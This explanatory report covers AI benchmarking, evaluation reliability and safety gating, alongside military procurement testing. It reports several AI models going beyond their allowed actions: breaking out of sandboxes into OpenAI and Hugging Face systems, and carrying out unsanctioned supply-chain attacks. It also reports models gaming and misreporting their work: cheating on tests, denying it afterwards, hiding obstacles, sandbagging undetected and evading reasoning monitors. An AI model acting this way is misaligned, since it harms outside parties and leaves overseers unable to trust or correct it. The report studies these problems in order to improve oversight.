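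The leaderboard's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) still lets companies test several versions privately. LMArena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, but does not require companies to publish the scores of versions they withdraw. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, had criticised LMArena for ignoring these unpublished scores in its first reply, because they would show how consistently a company builds good models.

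### What goes into a composite index

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis gives each of four categories a quarter of the total in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA, tasks in office software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf, questions about long documents | 5% |
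| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% |

Models with the same total can have very different strengths. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work but only 13.0 for science. Someone choosing a model for laboratory work would learn more from the component scores than from the total.

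As with trucks, the effect of a weight depends on the scale of the scores it multiplies. AA-Briefcase produces ratings like those on Chatbot Arena, and the index converts them to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points adds 5 points out of 100 on that benchmark and 0.75 points on the whole index. If the company had divided by 1,000, the same lead would count twice as much at the same official weight.

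The index also shows how a strict rule can have little effect on an average score. AutomationBench-AA includes guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start of a task and that the model must not break. Breaking one reduces the score for that task to zero, but the benchmark makes up only 5 per cent of the index. On version 4.3, Astra shared first place with 53 points, about 3.4 of them from AutomationBench-AA. If Astra had broken a guardrail in all 657 tasks, it would have dropped to about 49.6 points and still placed around fourth.

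A new version of an index can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 of its index in August 2026 and 51 on version 4.3 in September. Between those versions, the company added harder tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which it said the best models had run out of room to improve (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It also gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on.

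What the index measures as "intelligence" has also changed. GDPval-AA was the most heavily weighted test in June, at 20 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its weight was 10 per cent by September, and it no longer counts towards the score in version 5.0.1.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety.

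A safety benchmark lacks what psychologists call discriminant validity if it simply tracks another quality, such as capability, that it was not meant to measure. If safety and capability scores have a correlation of 0.8, capability accounts for 64 per cent of the variation in safety scores (0.8 squared). The remaining 36 per cent includes luck as well as any separate safety quality. One way to look for that quality is to compare models of similar capability and see whether their safety scores still differ consistently.

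A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But it adds little to a comparison that already includes capability, and the correlation may not hold for future models.

Artificial Analysis announced a separate Safety Index in December 2026. It combines five evaluations of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and one of the five tests whether models still refuse when faced with common tricks. Including harmless requests is sensible because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. The tests measure how a model responds to requests, not what it might do unasked while carrying out a legitimate task.

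### Using benchmark scores in a purchase

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 to federal agencies on buying AI. It encourages performance-based contracts, in which an agency describes the results it wants and holds the supplier to them. A public benchmark can help an agency decide which products to consider, but it rarely describes the results a particular office needs.

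An agency that wanted to use a benchmark as a formal measure would have to specify in the solicitation the version, the harness, the effort setting, the number of attempts and who runs the test. Claude Opus 5 would have met a requirement of "at least 60 on the Intelligence Index" in August 2026 but not in September. Astra would meet "at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" in one harness but not in the other.

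To prevent bidders from training on the test tasks, the agency could keep them private while announcing the kind of work they cover, as Artificial Analysis does with some of its tests. If the agency drew the tasks from its own work and ran every bidder's system in the setup its staff would use, the scores would also be better evidence of how each product would perform there.

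## Dangerous behaviour that average AI scores do not show

Even an agency that tests AI systems on its own work will usually summarise each system's results as an average. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software, each attempt 10,000 office tasks and complete 90 per cent of them. Each time agent A fails, it leaves the task undone, and someone has to do it at a cost of $20. Agent B fails in the same way except once, when it deletes a customer database that costs $1 million to restore.

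| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless failures | 1,000 | 999 |
| Destructive failures | 0 | 1 |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of failures | $20,000 | $1,019,980 |

The averages match because the scoring rule records each task as 1 or 0, so the mean depends only on the number of 1s. A rule that subtracted points for damage would give the agents different scores, but only if the damage happened during the test. If agent B destroys something once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will do so during a 500-task benchmark.

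### Ten tasks in a row

An average also gives a poor idea of how long an agent can work without failing. If it succeeds with probability p on each of k independent tasks, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

For an agent with a 90 per cent success rate, the two chances soon move far apart.

| Attempts | At least one success | Success every time |
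|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 34.9% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

The last column is the relevant one for an office that gives the agent ten tasks in a row and checks none of them. The agent completes all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. To complete all ten 90 per cent of the time, it would have to succeed on about 98.95 per cent of single tasks.

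These figures assume independent results. An agent that always succeeds at nine kinds of task and always fails at the tenth also averages 90 per cent. Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each task several times, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines "outcome consistency" in this way. The paper also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money. An agent that reaches the right answer by a different route each time may eventually take a dangerous one. A consistent agent can also be dangerous, for example if it deletes the database every time.

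An attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a defence has to hold every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, applies this standard to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In one test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. For attacks that plant malicious instructions in material the model will read, OpenAI reports only an average. Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. If attacks were independent, a model with the lower rate would resist 100 in a row about 2 per cent of the time, and one with the higher rate about 81 per cent. For 1,000 attacks, the higher rate would give only a 12 per cent chance of resisting them all. Real attacks would not be independent, because an attacker would repeat whatever seemed to work.

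### Looking for rare behaviour

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Testers can therefore send one request many times and count the harmful answers, a method called repeated sampling. If a request produces a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, 100 tries have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

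Testers can also search deliberately for bad cases, by adjusting prompts until one triggers the dangerous behaviour or by training the model further to bring it out. This can find a fault quickly, as dropping a pistol at its worst angle can. But the fault may never come up in practice, and a search in the wrong place can miss a common one.

A third method is to extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test to the worst ones in a much larger deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way of doing this, mostly at Anthropic. They begin with the "elicitation probability" of each request, p, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They convert this into a score:

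s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities, which makes their pattern easier to see. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, shows that the top end of many distributions approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called Gumbel. If so, the score that only one request in n exceeds lies close to a straight line:

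log(1/n) = a × s + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to a larger number of requests, n. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log p by the same factor. For example, if the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01 per cent and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.1 per cent, the factor is 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts.

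| Requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably see no bad answers. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests are likely to include one that produces a bad answer about once in every 50 times it is sent.

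Many small probabilities can also add up when no single request is especially dangerous. The chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to 63 per cent.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for instructions on how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

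The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest, missed by a factor of about 250. Yet 72 per cent of the first method's forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority must have been far off. The first method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler one. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on one may release a model that isn't ready.

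In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers and counted those that contained useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the probability of the worst answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the test sample had made the model favour the bad answer, which is the case that matters most in practice. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it does in an open-ended task.

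The method depends on requests in use resembling those in the test. But attackers adapt to the model, and customers find new uses for it. The extrapolation is also long. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to 1,000 times larger than their samples, but they note that deployed models receive billions of requests a day, a million times more than a 1,000-request sample. They expect the line to continue that far, but nobody can easily check. Like any estimate of a hazard's probability, the forecast covers only behaviour that somebody has thought of.

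### What to do with a cheat

An AI agent is harder to score when it gets the right result by breaking the rules. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR reports a "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may need much less than ten hours to finish a task at that level.

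METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
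| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly had there been no shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Discarding it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

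None of the three treatments measures the hazard. If testers count cheating as failure, a model that breaks into the scoring system gets the same zero as one that gives up. Testers need to count cheating separately, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published such a count in July. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested had tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations at least some of the time. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The models often did not admit cheating when AISI asked them afterwards.

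Even AISI's cheating rate combines very different acts. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal, which could include looking up an answer or attacking a stranger's computer. A model that cheats less often could still do more damage if its violations were worse.

### Harm during an evaluation

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model. The company had run the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

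The main benchmark involved had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These tasks count only as failures in the score, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier approaches the longer they worked. Two models could both score zero on these tasks, one by stopping and the other by breaking into a company, much like agents A and B.

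The break-in didn't raise the score. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they carried on because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

An internal team at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related problem in early July did not understand its significance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed and failed to act on several such warning signs.

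### The UK comparison of Astra and Sol

AISI had a similar incident that month while running seven models through two simulated networks, 122 times in all. Some of the models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the most serious case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack). AISI later built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common this behaviour is.

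In September, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models on the same danger. It gave each model cybersecurity challenges in a simulation and recorded whether the model attacked simulated targets outside the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack.

| Model | Completed an out-of-scope attack |
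|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The test conditions matter a great deal. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the software meant to block such activity in the public product. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor would presumably have refused. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

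AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), adds that GPT-5.5's result comes from fewer runs. Some runs ended because they ran out of budget, so more attacks might have succeeded with more time. The researchers also sorted the runs into stages by hand after seeing them, which leaves room for judgement.

A completed attack requires both a willingness to attack and the skill to finish:

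completion rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts completed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs. If Astra finished 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol about 16 per cent, the completion rates would be 29.2 and 6.3 per cent, and the whole gap would be due to skill. AISI has some evidence that skill is not the only cause, because Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than the other two models, including some that came before a full attack. But some runs failed at an early stage, so the rates of these actions also partly reflect skill.

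Astra is the better attacker. In December, AISI reported on a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs and Sol never did. This result puts Astra's true success rate under the test conditions above about 76 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Those conditions were easier than AISI had intended, because a misconfiguration gave the models a head start and no human defenders were watching, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

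### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The company designed it after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model, meaning the one that best does what people intend. Socket objects in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them.

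Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI's test gave models a chance to take a forbidden shortcut much like the one its models had taken in July, and the company had put a lot of work into preventing a repeat. AISI's test gave them a chance to attack outsiders through software those outsiders use. A model can become less likely to take the shortcut without becoming less likely to attack outsiders, just as a pistol can pass a drop test at five angles and fire when dropped at a sixth. AISI's independence from the company selling the model is a reason to give its result more weight, but the programming tasks still matter because they may be closer to what most customers do.

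The comparison of Astra and Sol shows that a more capable model, with better results on its developer's alignment tests, can still do worse on a serious hazard. But two models aren't enough to establish that hazards usually grow with capability, because any two qualities that differ between them will appear perfectly correlated. These two also come from the same company and differ in many other ways. The 29.2 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. AISI chose scenarios in which an attack was likely, so the test is closer to a worst case.

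### When a model recognises a test

AISI considered the main limitation of its comparison to be that Astra might have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a fraction a of its tests, then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 5 per cent of the time when it does not recognise a test. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of what they should expect in use. Tests can also overestimate the rate. A model might attack more freely in a simulation because nobody there can be hurt. If it attacked in 30 per cent of the tests it recognised and 1 per cent of the others, testers would measure about 24 per cent. AISI's figure for Astra could therefore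 be too high or too low. AISI judged from the transcripts and earlier incidents that it was only "possible" that Astra would try such an attack outside a simulation.

OpenAI's score of zero has the same weakness. In about half of Astra's runs on that test, its written reasoning discussed how its work would be graded. OpenAI calls this "metagaming" and can count it only when a model writes it down. A few days after releasing Astra, the company added a caution to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

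Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. They also measured evaluation awareness, examining separately whether the models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so. A model may have this ability without showing it, so testers who look only for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" can underestimate it.

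Real test environments also contain many clues. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in an isolated test environment worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI had already taken steps to hide such information.

Testers can try to make a simulation more convincing, or read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the simulation. But the reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its reasoning, and was less likely to include incriminating details. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI did not report that Astra hides its intentions in normal use.

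METR saw similar signs in Sol, including reasoning about the test environment and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It found this partly reassuring, because such visible faults suggested OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release can't distinguish this from real improvement without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which it did not have for Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

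## Keeping criteria fixed while still catching an unlisted hazard

A buyer can prevent most of the ways of missing a hazard without changing its criteria partway through a competition, but each precaution has a drawback.

| Remedy | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gate | A known hazard with too little weight | Rejects some sound designs |
| Power to disqualify | A hazard no criterion covers, if testing reveals it | Room for favouritism, and protests |
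| Search for failure modes before setting criteria | A missing criterion | Engineers' time and a longer list |
| Varied test cases | Test conditions that hide a fault | Results that are harder to compare |
| Two designs in operational testing | Choosing too early | A second set of samples and tests |
| Award conditional on later tests | Choosing too early, in part | Little leverage once the rival has gone |
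| Monitoring after fielding | Faults too rare for any test | Someone may get hurt first |

None of these helps when a broad rating hides a difference. A simple remedy is to show the deciding official the measurements beside the ratings and ask for a written reason for disregarding any measured difference.

### Gates and the power to disqualify

A gate works only if the buyer knows about the hazard in time to write a test for it. Gates also reject some sound designs by chance. With ten gates and an independent 2 per cent chance of failing each one, a sound design has about an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one.

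A gate binds the buyer as well as the bidders. Under the rule GAO applied in the pistol case, an agency may waive an important requirement only if the winning product will still meet the agency's actual needs and the waiver doesn't prejudice other bidders. This makes it hard for an official to waive a gate for a favoured bidder, but also hard to correct one that was badly written.

A power to disqualify can deal with hazards that nobody listed. The Army's version in the pistol competition covered "safety issues", a phrase vague enough to include almost anything. Bidders would have more protection if the solicitation limited the power to hazards that could kill or permanently disable someone, named the officials who would decide, and gave the company time to respond to the evidence. Even a well-written clause won't help if the tests never reveal the hazard.

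### Looking harder before and during the tests

Before anyone writes the criteria, engineers can find more hazards by asking how this kind of product might hurt its users. For a pistol, they could collect accident reports from police forces. For a tanker, listing the forces between the boom and the receiving aircraft might have led someone to set a limit on stiffness. This works less well for a new kind of design, which has no accident record. It may also produce 60 hazards when the buyer can afford only ten tests, so someone still has to guess which hazards matter most.

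A buyer can also announce what it will test without revealing every test case. Suppose a dropped pistol fires if it lands at certain angles, which account for 5 per cent of possible landings. If a published standard tests only five fixed angles and none of them is among these, the pistol will pass however often testers repeat the drops. Twenty angles drawn at random have a 64 per cent chance of including a bad one, and 59 have a 95 per cent chance. Testers should draw one set and use it for every design, so that no bidder gets easier drops.

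Hiding the drop angles is fairer than hiding the scoring method, which the drone programme did in its second round, because bidders would still know that their pistols must not fire when dropped. But once companies have seen the test cases, the buyer needs new ones, and scores from different years become harder to compare.

### Two designs, or one on conditions

Keeping two designs through operational testing gives the buyer an alternative if the leader does badly. The Army lost that alternative when it sent only one pistol into its second phase. The second company has to keep a team together without knowing whether it will win, and may want payment for that. Buyers can afford this for pistols, but much less easily for aircraft, where developing a second design can cost billions.

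A cheaper arrangement is to choose one design and make production depend on later tests. When GAO ruled on Glock's protest, the Army had ordered from Sig Sauer only pistols and other items for testing, and production orders were to come after the second phase. But an unacceptable rating in the second phase meant only that the company "might not" receive the full production contract, whereas in the first phase it made a design ineligible.

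Conditions are also harder to enforce once the competing design has been eliminated. DOT&E reports that in November 2017 the Army gave both versions of the pistol a conditional materiel release, which allows a service to issue equipment that still has unresolved problems. The release covered ball ammunition, although engineers did not yet know why the pistols had trouble with it. By then, rejecting the pistol would probably have required a new competition.

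### Monitoring after fielding

Some faults are so rare that they appear only when a large number of units are in use. If each of the US military's roughly 400,000 pistols had a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of firing because of some fault, about four would fire that way every year. A test of five pistols would almost certainly miss the fault. Monitoring could find it, but only after somebody had been in danger, and investigators would have to distinguish the fault from an ordinary trigger pull.

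Monitoring software is faster. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model bypassed the controls meant to keep it offline during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. An AI agent can take many actions in that time.

### Why Congress created an independent test office

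All these remedies depend on testers who will report bad news about a weapon their superiors want. In the early 1980s, each armed service judged the operational tests of its own weapons. Senator Warren's office (2025) says Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, over concerns that the services weren't testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers weren't getting the information they needed.

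In 1983 Congress created an office to oversee the services' weapons tests, through the defence authorisation act for the following year. Its director is a civilian, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the plans for major programmes, has access to the data, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. This makes it harder for a programme manager to keep a bad result inside the service.

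### The Bradley and live-fire testing

The 1983 law left open how realistic some tests had to be, which became a public dispute over the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry along with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. James Burton, an Air Force colonel in the defence secretary's office, wanted the Army to load Bradleys for battle and fire at them with the weapons a Soviet force would use. The Army preferred to start by testing separate components and vehicles without live ammunition, and to estimate much of the danger with computer models.

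The Army argued that testing empty vehicles was more practical because engineers could fire many shots at one, whereas a loaded vehicle that burns out gives one result and destroys much of the evidence. But much of the danger to the soldiers inside came from burning fuel and exploding ammunition, which an empty vehicle doesn't contain. The Army eventually fired at loaded Bradleys too. It later moved some of the ammunition and added armour and liners that catch fragments.

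In 1986, Congress required realistic tests of this kind. Before a vehicle or aircraft designed to protect its crew enters full production, the Pentagon must load one for combat and fire at it with weapons that an enemy would probably use. The law emphasises casualties and requires the tests to happen early enough for the maker to correct a fault. The defence secretary can waive the full-scale tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. Congress gave oversight of live-fire testing to DOT&E in the 1990s.

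The law prevents a service from leaving vulnerability to enemy fire off its list of criteria, but only because the Bradley had already drawn attention to that danger. A live-fire test wouldn't reveal a different kind of hazard, such as a tanker boom that was too stiff.

### What the office can stop

The director can hold up a major programme's operational test by refusing to approve the plan. The programme can't move beyond low-rate initial production, in which a factory makes limited numbers, until that test is complete and the director has reported to Congress. But the director can't cancel a weapon, and an unfavourable report doesn't by itself prevent full production. The Pentagon's leaders decide whether to begin full production, and Congress can refuse to fund it.

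DOT&E also tends to get involved too late to affect the choice between rivals. It approved the plan for the pistol trials at Fort Bragg, but those trials began seven months after the Army chose Sig Sauer. The Army then cleared the pistols for issue before DOT&E sent Congress its full report, planned for early 2018.

### The staff cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to "immediately eliminate" any non-statutory or redundant functions, according to a memo quoted by DefenseScoop. The office would shrink from 94 people, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and affected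 the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly.

He also expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The 48 staff posts could account for only a small part of that. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reports that he also ordered the removal of most contract staff, a group of 100 to 200 people. Even if all 200 went, the saving would be about $1.2 million for each staff member and contractor removed, so much of it would have to come from other spending.

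The watchdog group POGO, in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, objected to the cuts at the Pentagon's test office, arguing that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise and that the office still had a legal duty to oversee every major programme. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the cuts would cost service members' lives. In October 2025, she and Representative Donald Norcross warned that the cuts put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

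A year after the order, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) partly supported Hegseth's case, finding that the changes had streamlined some processes. But they had also reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. If the holders of all 31 remaining civilian posts, including the senior leader, oversaw programmes, each would have between five and six. Officials told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The end of work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

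Those officials may have an interest in a larger office, but GAO itself concluded that effective oversight would be challenging if the staff limits continued. The officials also worried that the services could use "middle tier" programmes, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programmes. As of June 2026, the office was reviewing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

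### Capability thresholds and outside evaluators

AI developers largely set their own gates. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company applies stricter safeguards. Each marks a point at which a model becomes more dangerous, unlike a threshold in procurement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at the "critical" level for cybersecurity could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

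When OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra could reach that level, it delayed the release to do more safety testing. It then limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also describes training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

A developer can set a capability threshold before the model exists, as a buyer does with a gate. But the threshold is about what a model can do, so a model that follows its instructions and one that ignores them can both reach it. It also works only if the model performs as well as it can in the tests.

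Outside evaluators can catch some of what a developer misses. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. An early variant, tested with the external filters switched off, had rarely refused requests about evading safety screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection to one that already worked.

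Evaluators don't always agree. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator thezvi, notes that Sequitur Research found large improvements in the model's biological capabilities, whereas SecureBio found both gains and declines. He suspects that the model was holding back in some tests.

### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always accurately report what it had done. This was separate from the September training incident, which involved a different model.

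GPT-6.1 was less inclined than earlier models to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against staying within limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI treated the model's faults as grounds for stopping the release, whereas a weighted sum might have let its persistence make up for them.

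It is only partly clear whether OpenAI fixed this gate in advance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, from early September, mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". The system card OpenAI published with that model included tests of whether it obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. So OpenAI had publicly identified the relevant qualities before it made the decision. But the overview describes a gate on internal use, not public release, and press accounts of the decision do not give a score that GPT-6.1 needed to reach, so Jain's "bar" could have been a number or a judgement.

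Outsiders had little information for checking OpenAI's decision to hold back the model. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original report did not say which. The decision was costly for OpenAI, so there is little reason to suspect that the company invented the problem. An unpublished standard would be more worrying if a company used it to justify a release.

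That release came on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then cut off its most capable models' internet access and resumed training them. According to OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

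OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. A rule that no model may do worse than its predecessor on any alignment test would therefore have stopped GPT-6.2 as well. OpenAI may have judged GPT-6.2's decline to be smaller or less serious, which would be a reasonable distinction, but a published pass mark would have let others check it. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning, so even a clear pass would be harder to interpret.

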